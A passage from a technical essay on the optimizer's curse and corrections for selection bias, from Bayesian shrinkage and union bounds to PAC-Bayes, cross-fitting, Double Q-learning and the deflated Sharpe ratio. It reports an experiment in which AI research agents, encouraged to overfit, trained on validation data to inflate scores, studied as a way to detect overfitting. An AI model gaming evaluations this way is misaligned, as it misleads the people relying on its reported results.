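Christian Smith, who used to run the main cost-effectiveness analyses at the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that philanthropists can use the remedy in most of the cases where they would want it. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he writes that it may be excellent for an organization with many past forecasts and precisely measured outcomes, but that few charitable programs have been measured well and many causes are new. He calls it a "wrong-way reduction", a borrowed term for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure requiring something nobody has, in this case the prior. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had suggested using intuition to supply one. Smith replies that this is ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more reliable than it is.

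Taking estimates at face value, without a prior, gives the same answers as using an extremely wide prior, under which enormous true values are as plausible as modest ones. An analyst who picks a wide prior to be cautious therefore ends up with too little shrinkage. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that Smith and Winkler's remedy leaves some of the overstatement in place because people's priors are generally wider than the true distribution.

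Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argues in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* that the Bayesian remedy assumes the prior and the variance estimates are perfect. If either has a large flaw somewhere, he writes, a search over a very wide space will tend to find and amplify it.

Suppose the true values and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, but the analyst's prior is too wide and gives the true values a standard deviation of 2. The right b is 0.5, but the analyst uses 0.8. The winner's lead averages κ(N)·√2, so the remaining overstatement averages 0.3 × √2 × κ(N), or about 0.42·κ(N).

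| Candidates N | Forecast for the winner | Its true value | Remaining overstatement | How often the "95%" lower limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| 100 | 2.84 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 3.67 | 2.29 | 1.38 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.50 | 3.44 | 2.06 | 20% |

The wrong prior removes 40% of the overstatement at every N, and the remaining 60% grows at the same rate as it would without correction. The last column gives the chance that the winner's true value exceeds the limit the analyst believes is 95% safe. With one candidate, the wide prior does no harm and the limit is slightly conservative, but with a million candidates the limit fails four times in five.

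This supports Yudkowsky's argument, with two qualifications. First, an analyst who assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 would instead understate the winner's value by the same 0.42·κ(N). Second, a wide search would expose the original analyst's mistake. Under that analyst's model, the estimates should have a standard deviation of 2.24, but their actual standard deviation is 1.41, and the difference is obvious with 100 candidates.

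Mistakes about the noise are harder to detect, because the analyst can infer only the sum s² + e² from the estimates. An analyst who believes that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is really 1 will use empirical Bayes to attribute the excess variation to real differences and set b at 0.875. The estimates will still fit the model, and the remaining overstatement will be 0.53·κ(N), or 2.6 for a million candidates.

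A flaw that affects only a few candidates is worse still. Suppose the analyst has the right prior and noise level for 99% of candidates, but the other 1% have noise with a standard deviation of 3 that the analyst takes to be 1. One of these badly measured candidates wins about 13% of the time in a search of 100, about half the time in a search of 1,000, and almost always in a search of a million. In the largest search, the winner's estimate averages about 12.2. The analyst halves this to 6.1, but the winner's true value averages only 1.2, while the best-looking of the well-measured candidates would have been worth 3.4. Tweedie's formula does not help, because under it the long tail of the histogram counts as evidence that some candidates really are exceptional, so the estimate falls only to about 11.

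### Where the two positions part

That last failure is not a reason to prefer counting, because both approaches require knowing how noisy each estimate is. A union bound for a million candidates deducts 5.80 standard errors, but if the analyst has the standard error wrong, the supposed lower limit for the badly measured winner is still about 6.4.

The union bound holds for any true values, so the analyst who thought the prior had a standard deviation of 2 could have used it safely. The Bayesian result holds on average over true values drawn from the stated prior, and can be badly wrong for a different population. But when the prior is right, the union bound gives lower limits than the Bayesian needs. For example, when the prior and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the candidate with the highest estimate out of a million has a true value of 3.44 on average. A Bayesian with the right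 prior forecasts exactly that and sets a 95% lower limit of about 2.28, while the union bound's lower limit averages 1.08. With 100 candidates, the Bayesian limit is 0.61 and the union bound's is −0.35, so a chooser who could keep a current option worth 0 would adopt the winner using the Bayesian limit but usually reject it using the union bound.

The better rule depends on where the candidates come from. A company with thousands of earlier tests of similar designs knows roughly how much such designs differ, and would pass over good options if it guarded against every conceivable set of true values. A funder comparing a few unfamiliar causes has no such record, and the more causes it considers, the more its forecast for the winner depends on the part of the prior it knows least about.

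## What should be counted when the class is huge or the search is adaptive?

The union bound counts every candidate in the class, including hopeless ones and near copies that add little to the overstatement. In an adaptive search, it is hard even to say what the count is, because the searcher uses each result to decide what to test next. Someone who tunes a machine learning model this way may try 50 versions, out of an astronomical number of programs they could have written. Counting every possible program gives a bound too loose to be useful, but 50 is too few, because different results would have led them to try different versions.

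### How much the choice depends on the noise

Russo and Zou's mutual-information bound avoids counting candidates. If every estimate has a sub-Gaussian error of scale σ, then

expected overstatement ≤ σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the identity of the chosen candidate, w, and the list of estimates, V. It is the difference between two entropies:

I = H(w) − H(w | V), where H(w) = Σ P(w = i) · ln(1/P(w = i)).

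The true values are fixed here, and the probabilities describe what would happen if the measurements were repeated. H(w) measures how unpredictable the choice is before anyone sees the estimates, and H(w | V) measures how unpredictable it remains afterwards.

Suppose N candidates are equally good, their estimates have independent noise of the same size, and the chooser picks the one with the highest estimate. Each candidate wins with probability 1/N, so H(w) is ln N. The estimates determine the winner, so H(w | V) is zero and I is ln N, which gives the familiar σ√(2 ln N). If the chooser instead picks at random from the top k, H(w) is still ln N, but H(w | V) is ln k because k equally likely choices remain once the estimates are known. I is then ln(N/k). If the chooser picks before seeing the estimates, they carry no information about w, so I and the expected overstatement are both zero.

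The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

Learning that candidate i won changes the distribution of its error. If the new distribution has divergence D from the old one, the mean of a sub-Gaussian error can rise from zero to at most σ√(2D). The average of D over the possible winners is at most I, so by Jensen's inequality the winner's expected error is at most σ√(2I).

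The bound shrinks automatically when many candidates have little chance of being selected, even if the number of candidates stays the same. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates with independent normal errors and equal true values, except for one that could be better. If that candidate has no advantage, I is ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the bound is 3.72 standard errors. If it is four standard errors ahead, it wins about 76% of the time, I falls to about 2.2, and the bound falls to 2.09 standard errors. The actual overstatement is then about 1.09 standard errors.

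A choice can also depend heavily on the data without depending on the errors in the estimates. Biologists often screen thousands of markers by keeping those whose measurements vary the most, and then estimate the average level of each. In normally distributed data, the sample variance is independent of the sample mean, so picking the marker with the highest sample variance gives an I of zero and an unbiased estimate of its average level, however many markers were screened.

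Adding randomness to the choice can reduce I. In another simulation, Russo and Zou hid 1,000 real effects among 100,000 null ones and reported 100 candidates, drawn at random with a strong preference for high estimates. The reported estimates were less overstated than those of the top 100. When the real effects were strong, nearly all the reported candidates were real under either rule, but when they were moderate, the random draw included fewer real effects.

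Mutual information does not account for near copies. If 1,000 equally good candidates have almost identical errors, tiny differences decide which one wins, so the mutual information is still ln 1,000 even though the overstatement is close to zero. The bound also covers only the average over repeated searches. And mutual information depends on the true values, which the chooser doesn't know, so in practice it is better suited to explaining why overstatement differs between searches than to setting a penalty.

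### Counting only close competitors

Two corrections by the statisticians Tijana Zrnic and William Fithian provide a penalty. Both use the data to drop candidates that could not plausibly have won.

Zrnic and Fithian (2022), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, split the allowed failure probability δ into a small part ν and the remainder. For candidates with m rewards between 0 and 1, the method has three steps:

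1. Calculate the union-bound width for all N candidates at failure probability ν, which is u = √(ln(2N/ν)/(2m)).
2. Keep the candidates whose estimates are within 4u of the winner's. Call their number k.
3. Calculate the winner's limit as if there had been only k candidates, at failure probability δ − ν.

The 4u comes from imagining a second data set. If every estimate is within u of its true value in both sets, each estimate differs between them by at most 2u. A candidate that trails the winner by more than 4u in the first set therefore could not overtake it in the second.

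Using the data to decide which competitors to count does not bring the selection problem back. The set of candidates that could win when every estimate is within u of the truth depends only on the true values, so a union bound over it is valid. Except with probability ν, step 2 keeps every candidate in this set, so the limit in step 3 is at least as wide as it needs to be.

In the earlier example of a million policies and 10,000 observations, with δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.005, the width for the full class is 0.030. If only ten policies have estimates within about 0.126 of the winner's, the width falls to 0.017, not far above the 0.014 for a single policy chosen in advance.

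The later method, the zoom correction, does not split the failure probability. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a simple version that removes candidates one at a time. The analyst starts with the union-bound width for all N candidates and checks the one furthest behind the winner. If it trails by more than four widths, the analyst removes it, deducts a tiny amount from δ to cover the chance that this was a mistake, and recalculates the width for N − 1. The analyst repeats this until the last-placed remaining candidate is within four widths of the winner.

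For example, suppose ten of 1,000 candidates have nearly equal estimates and the other 990 trail by 20 standard errors. The union bound for 1,000 candidates uses 4.06 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The zoom correction reduces the lower side to 2.81, almost exactly the value for ten candidates. If only one candidate led and the other 999 trailed by that much, the lower side would be about 1.96, the usual value for a single estimate.

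But if the 990 trailed by 15 standard errors, the correction would not remove any of them, because four widths is 16.2 standard errors. Candidates that far behind have no realistic chance of winning, so the method is still very cautious. It helps most when the candidates vary widely in quality, as they do on public leaderboards that list old models beside new ones. Zrnic and Fithian tested it on image classifiers and on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two language models. In all four comparisons, the interval for the top model was much narrower than under the full union bound. The method also lists the models that might truly be the best, and for win rates on Chatbot Arena it cut this list from nine models to six.

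Neither method requires the analyst to know how the errors are related. An analyst who does know can simulate the largest error instead of using the union bound in the zoom correction, which narrows the interval when many candidates are near copies of each other.

### Giving some candidates more weight than others

The union bound works just as well if the policies get unequal shares of the failure probability δ. Before seeing the data, the analyst assigns each policy π a weight P(π), with the weights adding up to at most one, and allows it a failure probability of δ·P(π). By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ no policy's estimate exceeds its true value by more than

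√([ln(1/P(π)) + ln(1/δ)]/(2m)).

If every policy in the class has the same weight, ln(1/P(π)) equals ln|Π|. Unequal weights allow the class to be infinite and give a smaller penalty to a policy that seemed natural in advance than to an obscure one.

The analyst can set the weights by length of description. If the analyst fixes a binary code in advance, in which no description is the beginning of another, a policy with a b-bit description can have weight 2^(−b). Then ln(1/P(π)) is 0.69b. With 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.022 for a 10-bit policy, 0.060 for a 100-bit policy and 0.187 for a 1,000-bit policy. The penalty depends on the length of the chosen policy's description, however many policies with longer descriptions the class contains.

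PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to a chooser who ends up with a probability distribution Q over policies instead of a single one. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes them as a generalization of the union bound. In the version given in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), with probability at least 1 − δ, the average overstatement under every Q is at most

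√([D(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)]/(2m)).

The divergence of Q from P replaces ln|Π|. If Q puts all its probability on one policy π, D(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(π)), so the bound is the same as the previous one except for the term ln(2m).

PAC-Bayes bounds deal with near copies by spreading Q over many similar policies, which reduces the divergence. Suppose a policy has ten parameters between 0 and 1, and P treats all settings as equally likely. If Q puts all its weight on one exact setting, the divergence is infinite. If Q covers a range of 0.05 in each parameter, the divergence is 10 ln 20, or about 30, and the penalty with 10,000 observations is 0.046. Narrowing the range to 0.001 raises the penalty to 0.064. If the policies within the wider range perform about equally well, the chooser loses little by picking one of them at random and gets the smaller penalty.

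P is usually called a prior, but it plays a different role from a prior in Bayesian shrinkage. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls it an analytical device, and the chooser may arrive at Q by any method. A wrong prior makes a Bayesian's forecasts wrong, whereas a poor P only makes the bound wide, as long as the analyst fixed P before seeing the data.

For records of past decisions, P is often the distribution behind the old policy, so the penalty grows as the new policy departs from the old one. Sakhi and colleagues learned policies by maximizing this kind of lower bound in 200 simulated problems. On average, the bound guaranteed 26% of the greatest possible improvement over the old policy, and the learned policies achieved 37%. The guarantee was unusually close to actual performance, given how loose bounds for whole policy classes can be. Analysts have also begun to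 apply the approach to large models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), for example, uses compression to build its guarantees.

### Adaptive search and the ladder

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the idea of short descriptions to AI agents that do machine learning research. Such an agent trains a model on one set of examples, scores it on a separate validation set, and uses the score to decide what to try next. The more often it consults the validation set, the more its choices may fit the quirks of those examples.

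Their main theorem, which they credit to Dwork and colleagues (2015), is a union bound over descriptions. It requires choosing, before seeing the validation data, a finite set of descriptions 𝓜 and a rule that turns each description into a model without using those data. If the loss on each example is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such model's average loss on the validation examples differs from its true average by at most the union-bound width for |𝓜| candidates.

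A description can be anything that determines the final model. In an adaptive search, the record of feedback is enough if the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, because the same feedback then always leads to the same model. The number of possible models is therefore at most the number of possible feedback records.

Limiting the feedback therefore tightens the bound. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a way to do this for machine learning competitions, where entrants can submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best.

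The Ladder is not a complete defense. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that its guarantee requires about a million validation examples for an error of 0.01, though the mechanism may do better in practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on the Ladder in which the attacker submits one feature after another and keeps whichever caused the last jump in the released score. In a test with shuffled outcomes, which no feature could really predict, all ten features chosen this way matched the leaderboard data by chance.

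Bertran and colleagues' ladder releases even less information. After each submission, the agent learns only whether the new model beat the best so far. They set limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements in advance. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the model at the j-th improvement depends only on when the j − 1 improvements after the first occurred. There are therefore at most C(49, j − 1) possible models at that improvement, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh.

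With 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05 split equally among the seven improvements, the first model's true accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of its validation accuracy, and the seventh's is within 4.7 points. All seven limits hold together with 95% probability.

The same theorem shows how much the type of feedback matters. These are the widths for the final model after 50 submissions and 5,000 examples:

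| What the searcher sees | Possible records | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 models are fixed | 50 (one per model) | 2.8 |
| One bit each time, at most seven improvements | 14 million | 4.7 |
| One bit each time, no limit on improvements | 2^49 | 6.1 |
| The exact accuracy each time | 5,001^50 | 20.7 |

The last width is a worst case, since few searchers would use every digit of every score. But it shows why counting only the 50 models guarantees nothing about an adaptive search.

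### What research agents need to know

Bertran and colleagues tested how much information the agents actually use. They ran agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus model on eight datasets and kept a holdout, a third set of examples that no agent could consult.

In the first experiment, an agent called the explorer saw exact validation scores and ran for up to several hundred rounds. Each time it found a new best model, a second agent read the explorer's notes and compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A fresh agent, the reproducer, then had to rebuild the model from only the prompt and the training data, without seeing the validation data or the explorer's code or notes.

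In the second experiment, the explorer received only the ladder's one-bit feedback. The last column below shows how far the lower limit for its final model is below the validation accuracy. The limit comes from a version of the bound that is tighter when accuracy is far from 50%.

| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Models reproduced from 32 tokens | Ladder limit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
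| Folktables | Predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.2 |
| Gene expression (synthetic) | Classify samples | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 2.1 |
| SST-2 | Classify the sentiment of text | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | Classify images into 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Train an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 | – |
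| HH-RLHF | Predict which answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 | – |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 | – |

With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 models. With 64 tokens, the total was also 38. On WikiText-103, the explorer had made about 30 unusual design choices, but a 16-token prompt was enough to match its result. At eight tokens, performance dropped sharply because the prompt no longer included details such as the batch size.

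The 5% margin makes this test easy to pass on some datasets. A reproducer with a blank prompt reached 91.1% accuracy on SST-2 and 79.2% on Folktables, both within 5% of the ladder explorer's final validation accuracies of 94.3% and 81.9%. The gene expression data are more convincing, because a blank prompt reached only 61.8%, compared with a final 74.9% in the ladder run.

On all eight datasets, over three runs each, models from the explorer with one-bit feedback performed as well on the holdout as models from an explorer that saw exact scores, or slightly better. The explorers seem to have found improvements large enough that knowing their exact size made little difference.

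The two experiments support guarantees about different models, and the ladder bound covers the explorer's own. Across the five classification datasets, the tighter limits ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, while validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. Some intervals for early and late models did not overlap, which confirms that the later models were truly better.

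The prompt bound covers only the reproducer's model. If the reproducer does as well as the explorer, that suggests the explorer's strategy was simple, but it does not limit the explorer's overstatement. The prompt bound is also much wider. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, allowing for every possible 32-token prompt gives a width of about 20 points. Most of those prompts are gibberish, so Bertran and colleagues suggest a PAC-Bayes version that weights each prompt by its probability under a language model. How to construct suitable weights is still an open question.

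Both guarantees assume that information about the validation data reaches the final model only through the prompt or the feedback. This assumption fails if the language model memorized some of the validation examples during its original training. The agents' gradual improvement and the failure of very short prompts are evidence against memorization, but only data collected after the model's training could rule it out.

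### Exposing overfitting with short prompts

If an explorer's high score comes from quirks of the validation set, a short prompt should not be able to pass that advantage on. Bertran and colleagues tested this by encouraging the explorers to overfit. They told the explorers to maximize validation performance by any means and let them read the validation examples directly. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 examples for CIFAR-10, or added errors to the labels.

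The explorers responded by training on the validation data. Of 102 models, 38 overfit, scoring more than 10% better on the validation set than on the holdout. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score for all 38, and for 6 of the other 64. As a test for overfitting, this shortfall therefore identified every case, with a false positive rate of 9%.

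This kind of overfitting was easy to detect because the trick required data that the reproducer did not have. An explorer that never sees the examples can still overfit by choosing the best of many similar models. This often overstates accuracy by only a point or two, and a reproducer could fall short of the explorer's score by that much and still pass a test with a 5% margin.

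## When can fresh data or resampling replace a penalty?

Someone who sets aside part of the data before a search begins can evaluate the winner without counting the candidates at all. The searcher chooses w using one part of the data, A, and estimates its value from the other part, B. If the observations are independent, the errors in B had no influence on the choice. So, whichever candidate won,

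E[V_B(w) − μ(w) | w] = 0.

This holds for any number of candidates, and for an adaptive search, as long as the search never used B. The winner's confidence limit is also as narrow as if it had been fixed in advance. For a million policies, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the union bound gave a width of 0.030. An even split leaves 5,000 observations to evaluate the winner and reduces the width to 0.019. By these formulas, an even split gives a smaller width than the union bound whenever there are more than 2/δ candidates, which is 40 here.

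### What held-out data cost

The searcher now chooses with less data. Suppose the true values and the noise are normal with the same variance. Halving the data doubles the noise variance, which lowers the winner's true advantage by 18% for any number of candidates. With 100 candidates, it falls from 1.77 to 1.45 standard deviations of the true values. The standard error of the winner's estimated value is also √2 times what it would be with all the data.

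The guarantee covers only one evaluation on B. If the searcher compares ten equally good finalists on B and picks the best, the winner's estimate is too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, the same as in any search over ten equally good candidates. Limiting the feedback from B, as the one-bit ladder does, makes this bias grow more slowly, but the guarantee then again depends on how many times B is used.

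Splitting can also change the quantity being measured. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (Bae, 2026) examines neural networks that plan delivery routes by generating many routes for each problem and keeping the shortest. Bae tested how much they would gain by generating more routes for some problems and fewer for others. When he chose the allocation and evaluated it on the same routes, the gain for three networks was 2.2% to 2.6%. When he split the routes in half, it was below 0.5%, and he concluded that there was no detectable gain. In a November 2026 correction, he calculated the true gains as 1.1% to 1.6%. Reusing the same routes had overstated the gain by counting noise, while splitting them had understated it because the best of half a pool of routes behaves differently from the best of the whole pool.

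A held-out test can also fail to confirm a real improvement. When the data are records of past decisions, a policy very different from the old one matches few of the records in B, so the estimate of its value is noisy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, account for the coming test when they choose a policy, by trading off its expected improvement against the expected ratio of improvement to standard error. The policy with the highest ratio makes only a small change to the old one. They point out that the usual corrections fix the forecast for a chosen policy but don't help find a better policy.

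### Cross-fitting

In cross-fitting, the analyst chooses a winner on half A of the data and estimates its value on half B, then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates.

With two options and equal halves, if both halves favor the same option, the average is that option's ordinary estimate from all the data, which is uncorrected and too high on average. If the halves disagree, each supplies its estimate for the option it ranked lower, so the result is too low on average. When the options are equally good, these biases cancel.

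This makes the two estimates' errors correlated. Berman and colleagues calculate a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, for two equally good options. The usual formula treats the estimates as independent, so the true variance is 32% larger than the formula gives. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval then contains the true value about 92% of the time.

When the options differ in true value, cross-fitting introduces a new error, because selecting with half the data leads to the wrong option more often than selecting with all of it. On average, the cross-fitted estimate never exceeds the true value of the best option, and it falls below that value whenever a worse option could look best in one half. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that this underestimate can be larger than the overestimate cross-fitting was meant to remove. For example, if the true values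 of two options are two standard errors apart, the higher estimate exceeds the best true value by only 0.05 standard errors on average, while the cross-fitted estimate falls short of it by 0.32.

Standard cross-validation splits the data into more than two parts, chooses on all but one and evaluates on the one left out. This brings the choice closer to the one all the data would give, but each evaluation rests on fewer observations. Even so, for normal errors and many other kinds, no estimator of the best option's value is unbiased for every set of true values. This is because an estimator's average changes smoothly with the true values, while the larger of two true values has a kink where they are equal.

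### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates the overstatement by repeating the selection on artificial datasets:

1. Draw a dataset of the original size from the original observations, with replacement.
2. Find the winner in this resample, and subtract its average in the original data from its average in the resample.
3. Repeat a few hundred times and average the differences.
4. Subtract the result from the original winner's estimate.

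The choice uses all the data, but the correction is usually too small. Step 2 treats the original estimates as true values, but noise makes them more spread out than the true values, and a wider spread means less overstatement. Suppose the candidates are equally good, with independent normal errors. Resampling then works as if the true values had the same variance as the noise, and the formula for candidates drawn from a population gives an average correction of κ(N)/√2 standard errors, which is 71% of the overstatement at every N. The uncorrected 29% is 0.17 standard errors for two candidates and 0.95 for a thousand.

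Statisticians have proposed repairs, such as drawing smaller resamples, in which the candidates' ranking changes more often, or treating candidates with similar estimates as tied. Each repair requires the analyst to choose a setting. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the results depended heavily on these settings, and very small resamples often produced too large a deduction.

### Conditional inference on winners

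*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) corrects the winner's estimate by conditioning on the fact that it won. Suppose the estimates for two options have independent normal errors with a standard error of one, and the runner-up's estimate is x. Given x, the winner's estimate must lie above it, so it follows a normal distribution truncated below x. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the winner's observed estimate would be the median of this truncated distribution. The lower and upper ends of a 95% interval are the true values for which the observed estimate would be at the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles, respectively.

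The correction shrinks as the winner's lead grows. The deduction is negligible when the winner leads by three standard errors, 0.31 standard errors when it leads by one, 1.07 when it leads by half, and 6.8 when it leads by a tenth. The last deduction is so large because a very poor option rarely wins, and when it does, it usually wins by a tiny margin. The confidence intervals can be so wide that their average length is infinite.

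This calculation does not use the number of candidates. If the errors are independent, only the runner-up matters, but a wider search tends to bring the runner-up closer to the winner. The winner's average lead is 1.13 standard errors with two equally good candidates and 0.36 with a hundred.

Andrews and colleagues propose a hybrid method to limit the width. The analyst first calculates an interval wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once, with a small failure probability such as 0.5%, and then does the conditional calculation assuming that the winner's true value lies inside it. This caps the deduction at a level that grows with the number of candidates, from about 3.0 standard errors with two to 3.9 with fifty. The hybrid interval holds in 95% of all searches, but not necessarily in 95% of those that a particular candidate wins.

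They applied their corrections to an experiment on matching offers for charitable donations. The corrected estimates for the best-performing offer were below the lower end of the ordinary confidence interval. As Zrnic and Fithian note, the hybrid method relies on normal errors whose variances and correlations the analyst can estimate, and its intervals stay slightly wider than the ordinary ones even when the winner is obvious. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) narrows conditional intervals another way, by adding randomness to the choice, and sets the amount so that the choice does not get much worse.

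### Double estimators in Q-learning

In all these cases the correction comes after the choice. In reinforcement learning, an overestimate can also affect later choices. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state, including future rewards. After each action, it moves that action's estimate towards

reward + discount × highest estimate in the next state,

where the discount is a number below one. The highest estimate is too high on average, and each update passes some of this error back to an earlier state, where the next maximization adds more.

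Q-learning can greatly overestimate the value of actions. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* simulates a roulette player who can place 170 different bets or walk away for a payoff of $0. Nearly all the bets lose about five cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. A different schedule for the size of the updates reduced the estimates to about $9.60.

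Double Q-learning keeps two sets of action-value estimates and updates one at random after each action. The set being updated is used to pick the next action with the highest estimate, and the other set supplies that action's value. Since the two sets learn from different experiences, the errors that led to an action being picked do not inflate its supplied value. If both sets are unbiased, the expected supplied value is a weighted average of the actions' true values, so it cannot exceed the highest true value. It is lower if a worse action is sometimes picked, so the method, like cross-fitting, may underestimate the highest value instead of overestimating it.

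In roulette, Double Q-learning soon estimated correctly that the bets were nearly worthless. In a small maze with very noisy rewards, it earned clearly more reward per step than Q-learning, although its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly more accurate.

Choosing with one set of estimates and evaluating with another works fully only if the two sets are truly separate. Double DQN, a popular version of this method for neural networks, uses an older copy of the same network as the second set, so the two share many errors. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two sets of estimates that evaluate each other's choices. Across 57 Atari games, this reduced overestimation and improved overall performance compared with Double DQN.

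### Which correction works best?

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each design 20,000 times. They varied the difference between the options from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes (Cohen's d from 0 to 1).

They judged each method on seven targets. Three concern the overstatement: the average that remains after correction, its mean squared error, and how often a 95% interval contains the chosen option's true value. Three more apply the same measures to the true value of the best option, and the seventh is regret. For most of these targets, the table shows which method they recommend.

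| Cohen's d | Average overstatement | Average error against the best option's value | Interval coverage | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Sample splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Empirical likelihood or hybrid | Uncorrected |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected |

The paper's own proposal, empirical likelihood, finds the interval of values for the best option that are compatible with the data, without assuming normal errors. It first counts the options it cannot distinguish from the winner and widens the interval if there are any.

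Measured by mean squared error, the bootstrap did well when the options were equal, and either shrinkage or no correction did best when the options differed moderately. Cross-fitting did less well by this measure because removing the bias made the estimate more variable. A manager who needs to know whether a new design beats the current one may therefore be worse off with an unbiased estimate than with a slightly biased one.

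The uncorrected estimates had the lowest regret because they use all the data to pick an option. With 50 participants per option and a d of 0.2, the manager picks the worse option 16% of the time with all the data and 24% of the time with half. At a d of 0.5, the figures are 0.6% and 3.9%. Bootstrap correction has the same regret as no correction because it changes the forecast after the manager has chosen. A manager can likewise choose with all the data and use cross-fitting only for the forecast.

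These simulations provide little evidence about very wide searches. The largest, based on data from the testing platform Optimizely, had up to ten options, 82% of them with no effect, and 5,700 visitors in total. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few options, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number of options grew. The uncorrected estimates had the lowest regret throughout.

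### Corrections that ask for the number of trials

Investors who test trading strategies on past prices have only one history, and they have usually looked at all of it. Two corrections from finance therefore use the number of strategies tried.

Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) tests whether any strategy in a set beats a benchmark, such as holding the market index. The analyst calculates each strategy's average gain over the benchmark and records the highest. The analyst then repeatedly resamples blocks of dates, using the same dates for every strategy. For each resample, the analyst subtracts each strategy's original average from its resampled average and records the highest difference. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this difference is at least as high as the highest original average.

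Subtracting the original averages simulates a world in which no strategy has an advantage, so noise in the original estimates does not weaken the test the way it weakens the bootstrap correction. Using the same dates for every strategy preserves the correlations between them, so near copies of a strategy barely raise the threshold for significance. But the test treats strategies that are much worse than the benchmark as if they matched it, so adding many of them can keep the test from detecting a good one. Peter Hansen's 2005 revision reduces this problem.

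The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, uses an explicit formula. A strategy's Sharpe ratio, SR, is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If N independent strategies have no skill, the expected highest ratio is about

SR₀ = √V · [(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here V is the variance of the ratios across the trials, γ is Euler's constant, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The expression in square brackets approximates κ(N). For 100 strategies it gives 2.53, while the exact value is 2.51. With T returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is

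Φ[(SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − skew·SR + ¼(kurt − 1)·SR²)],

where Φ is the normal distribution function, and the skewness and kurtosis adjust for returns that are not normal. The usual requirement is a result above 95%.

Suppose the best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns. For a strategy with no skill, the standard error of the annual ratio would be about 1/√5, or 0.45, which we can use for √V.

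| Strategies tried | Expected best ratio with no skill | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Chance that the best reaches 1.5 with no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 96% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 79% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% | 33% |

With 100 strategies, the result fails the deflated ratio's 95% requirement. But luck alone would produce a best ratio this high only 4% of the time, so a Reality Check would narrowly reject the hypothesis that no strategy has skill. The two tests disagree because the deflated ratio uses the standard error of a single strategy's ratio, while the best of 100 ratios varies less than half as much. This makes the deflated ratio stricter than its 95% requirement suggests.

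Both methods fail if the analyst leaves out trials. An investor who tried 100 strategies but reports ten gets a deflated ratio of 96% instead of 79%, and passes. The error is larger if the ten are the most successful, because their ratios are close together, which makes V too small as well. Testing on returns earned after the search ended does not require a record of the trials, but those returns accumulate slowly. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 11 years of new returns before its average return is expected to be 1.645 standard errors above zero.

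## How large is the overstatement in AI systems that search?

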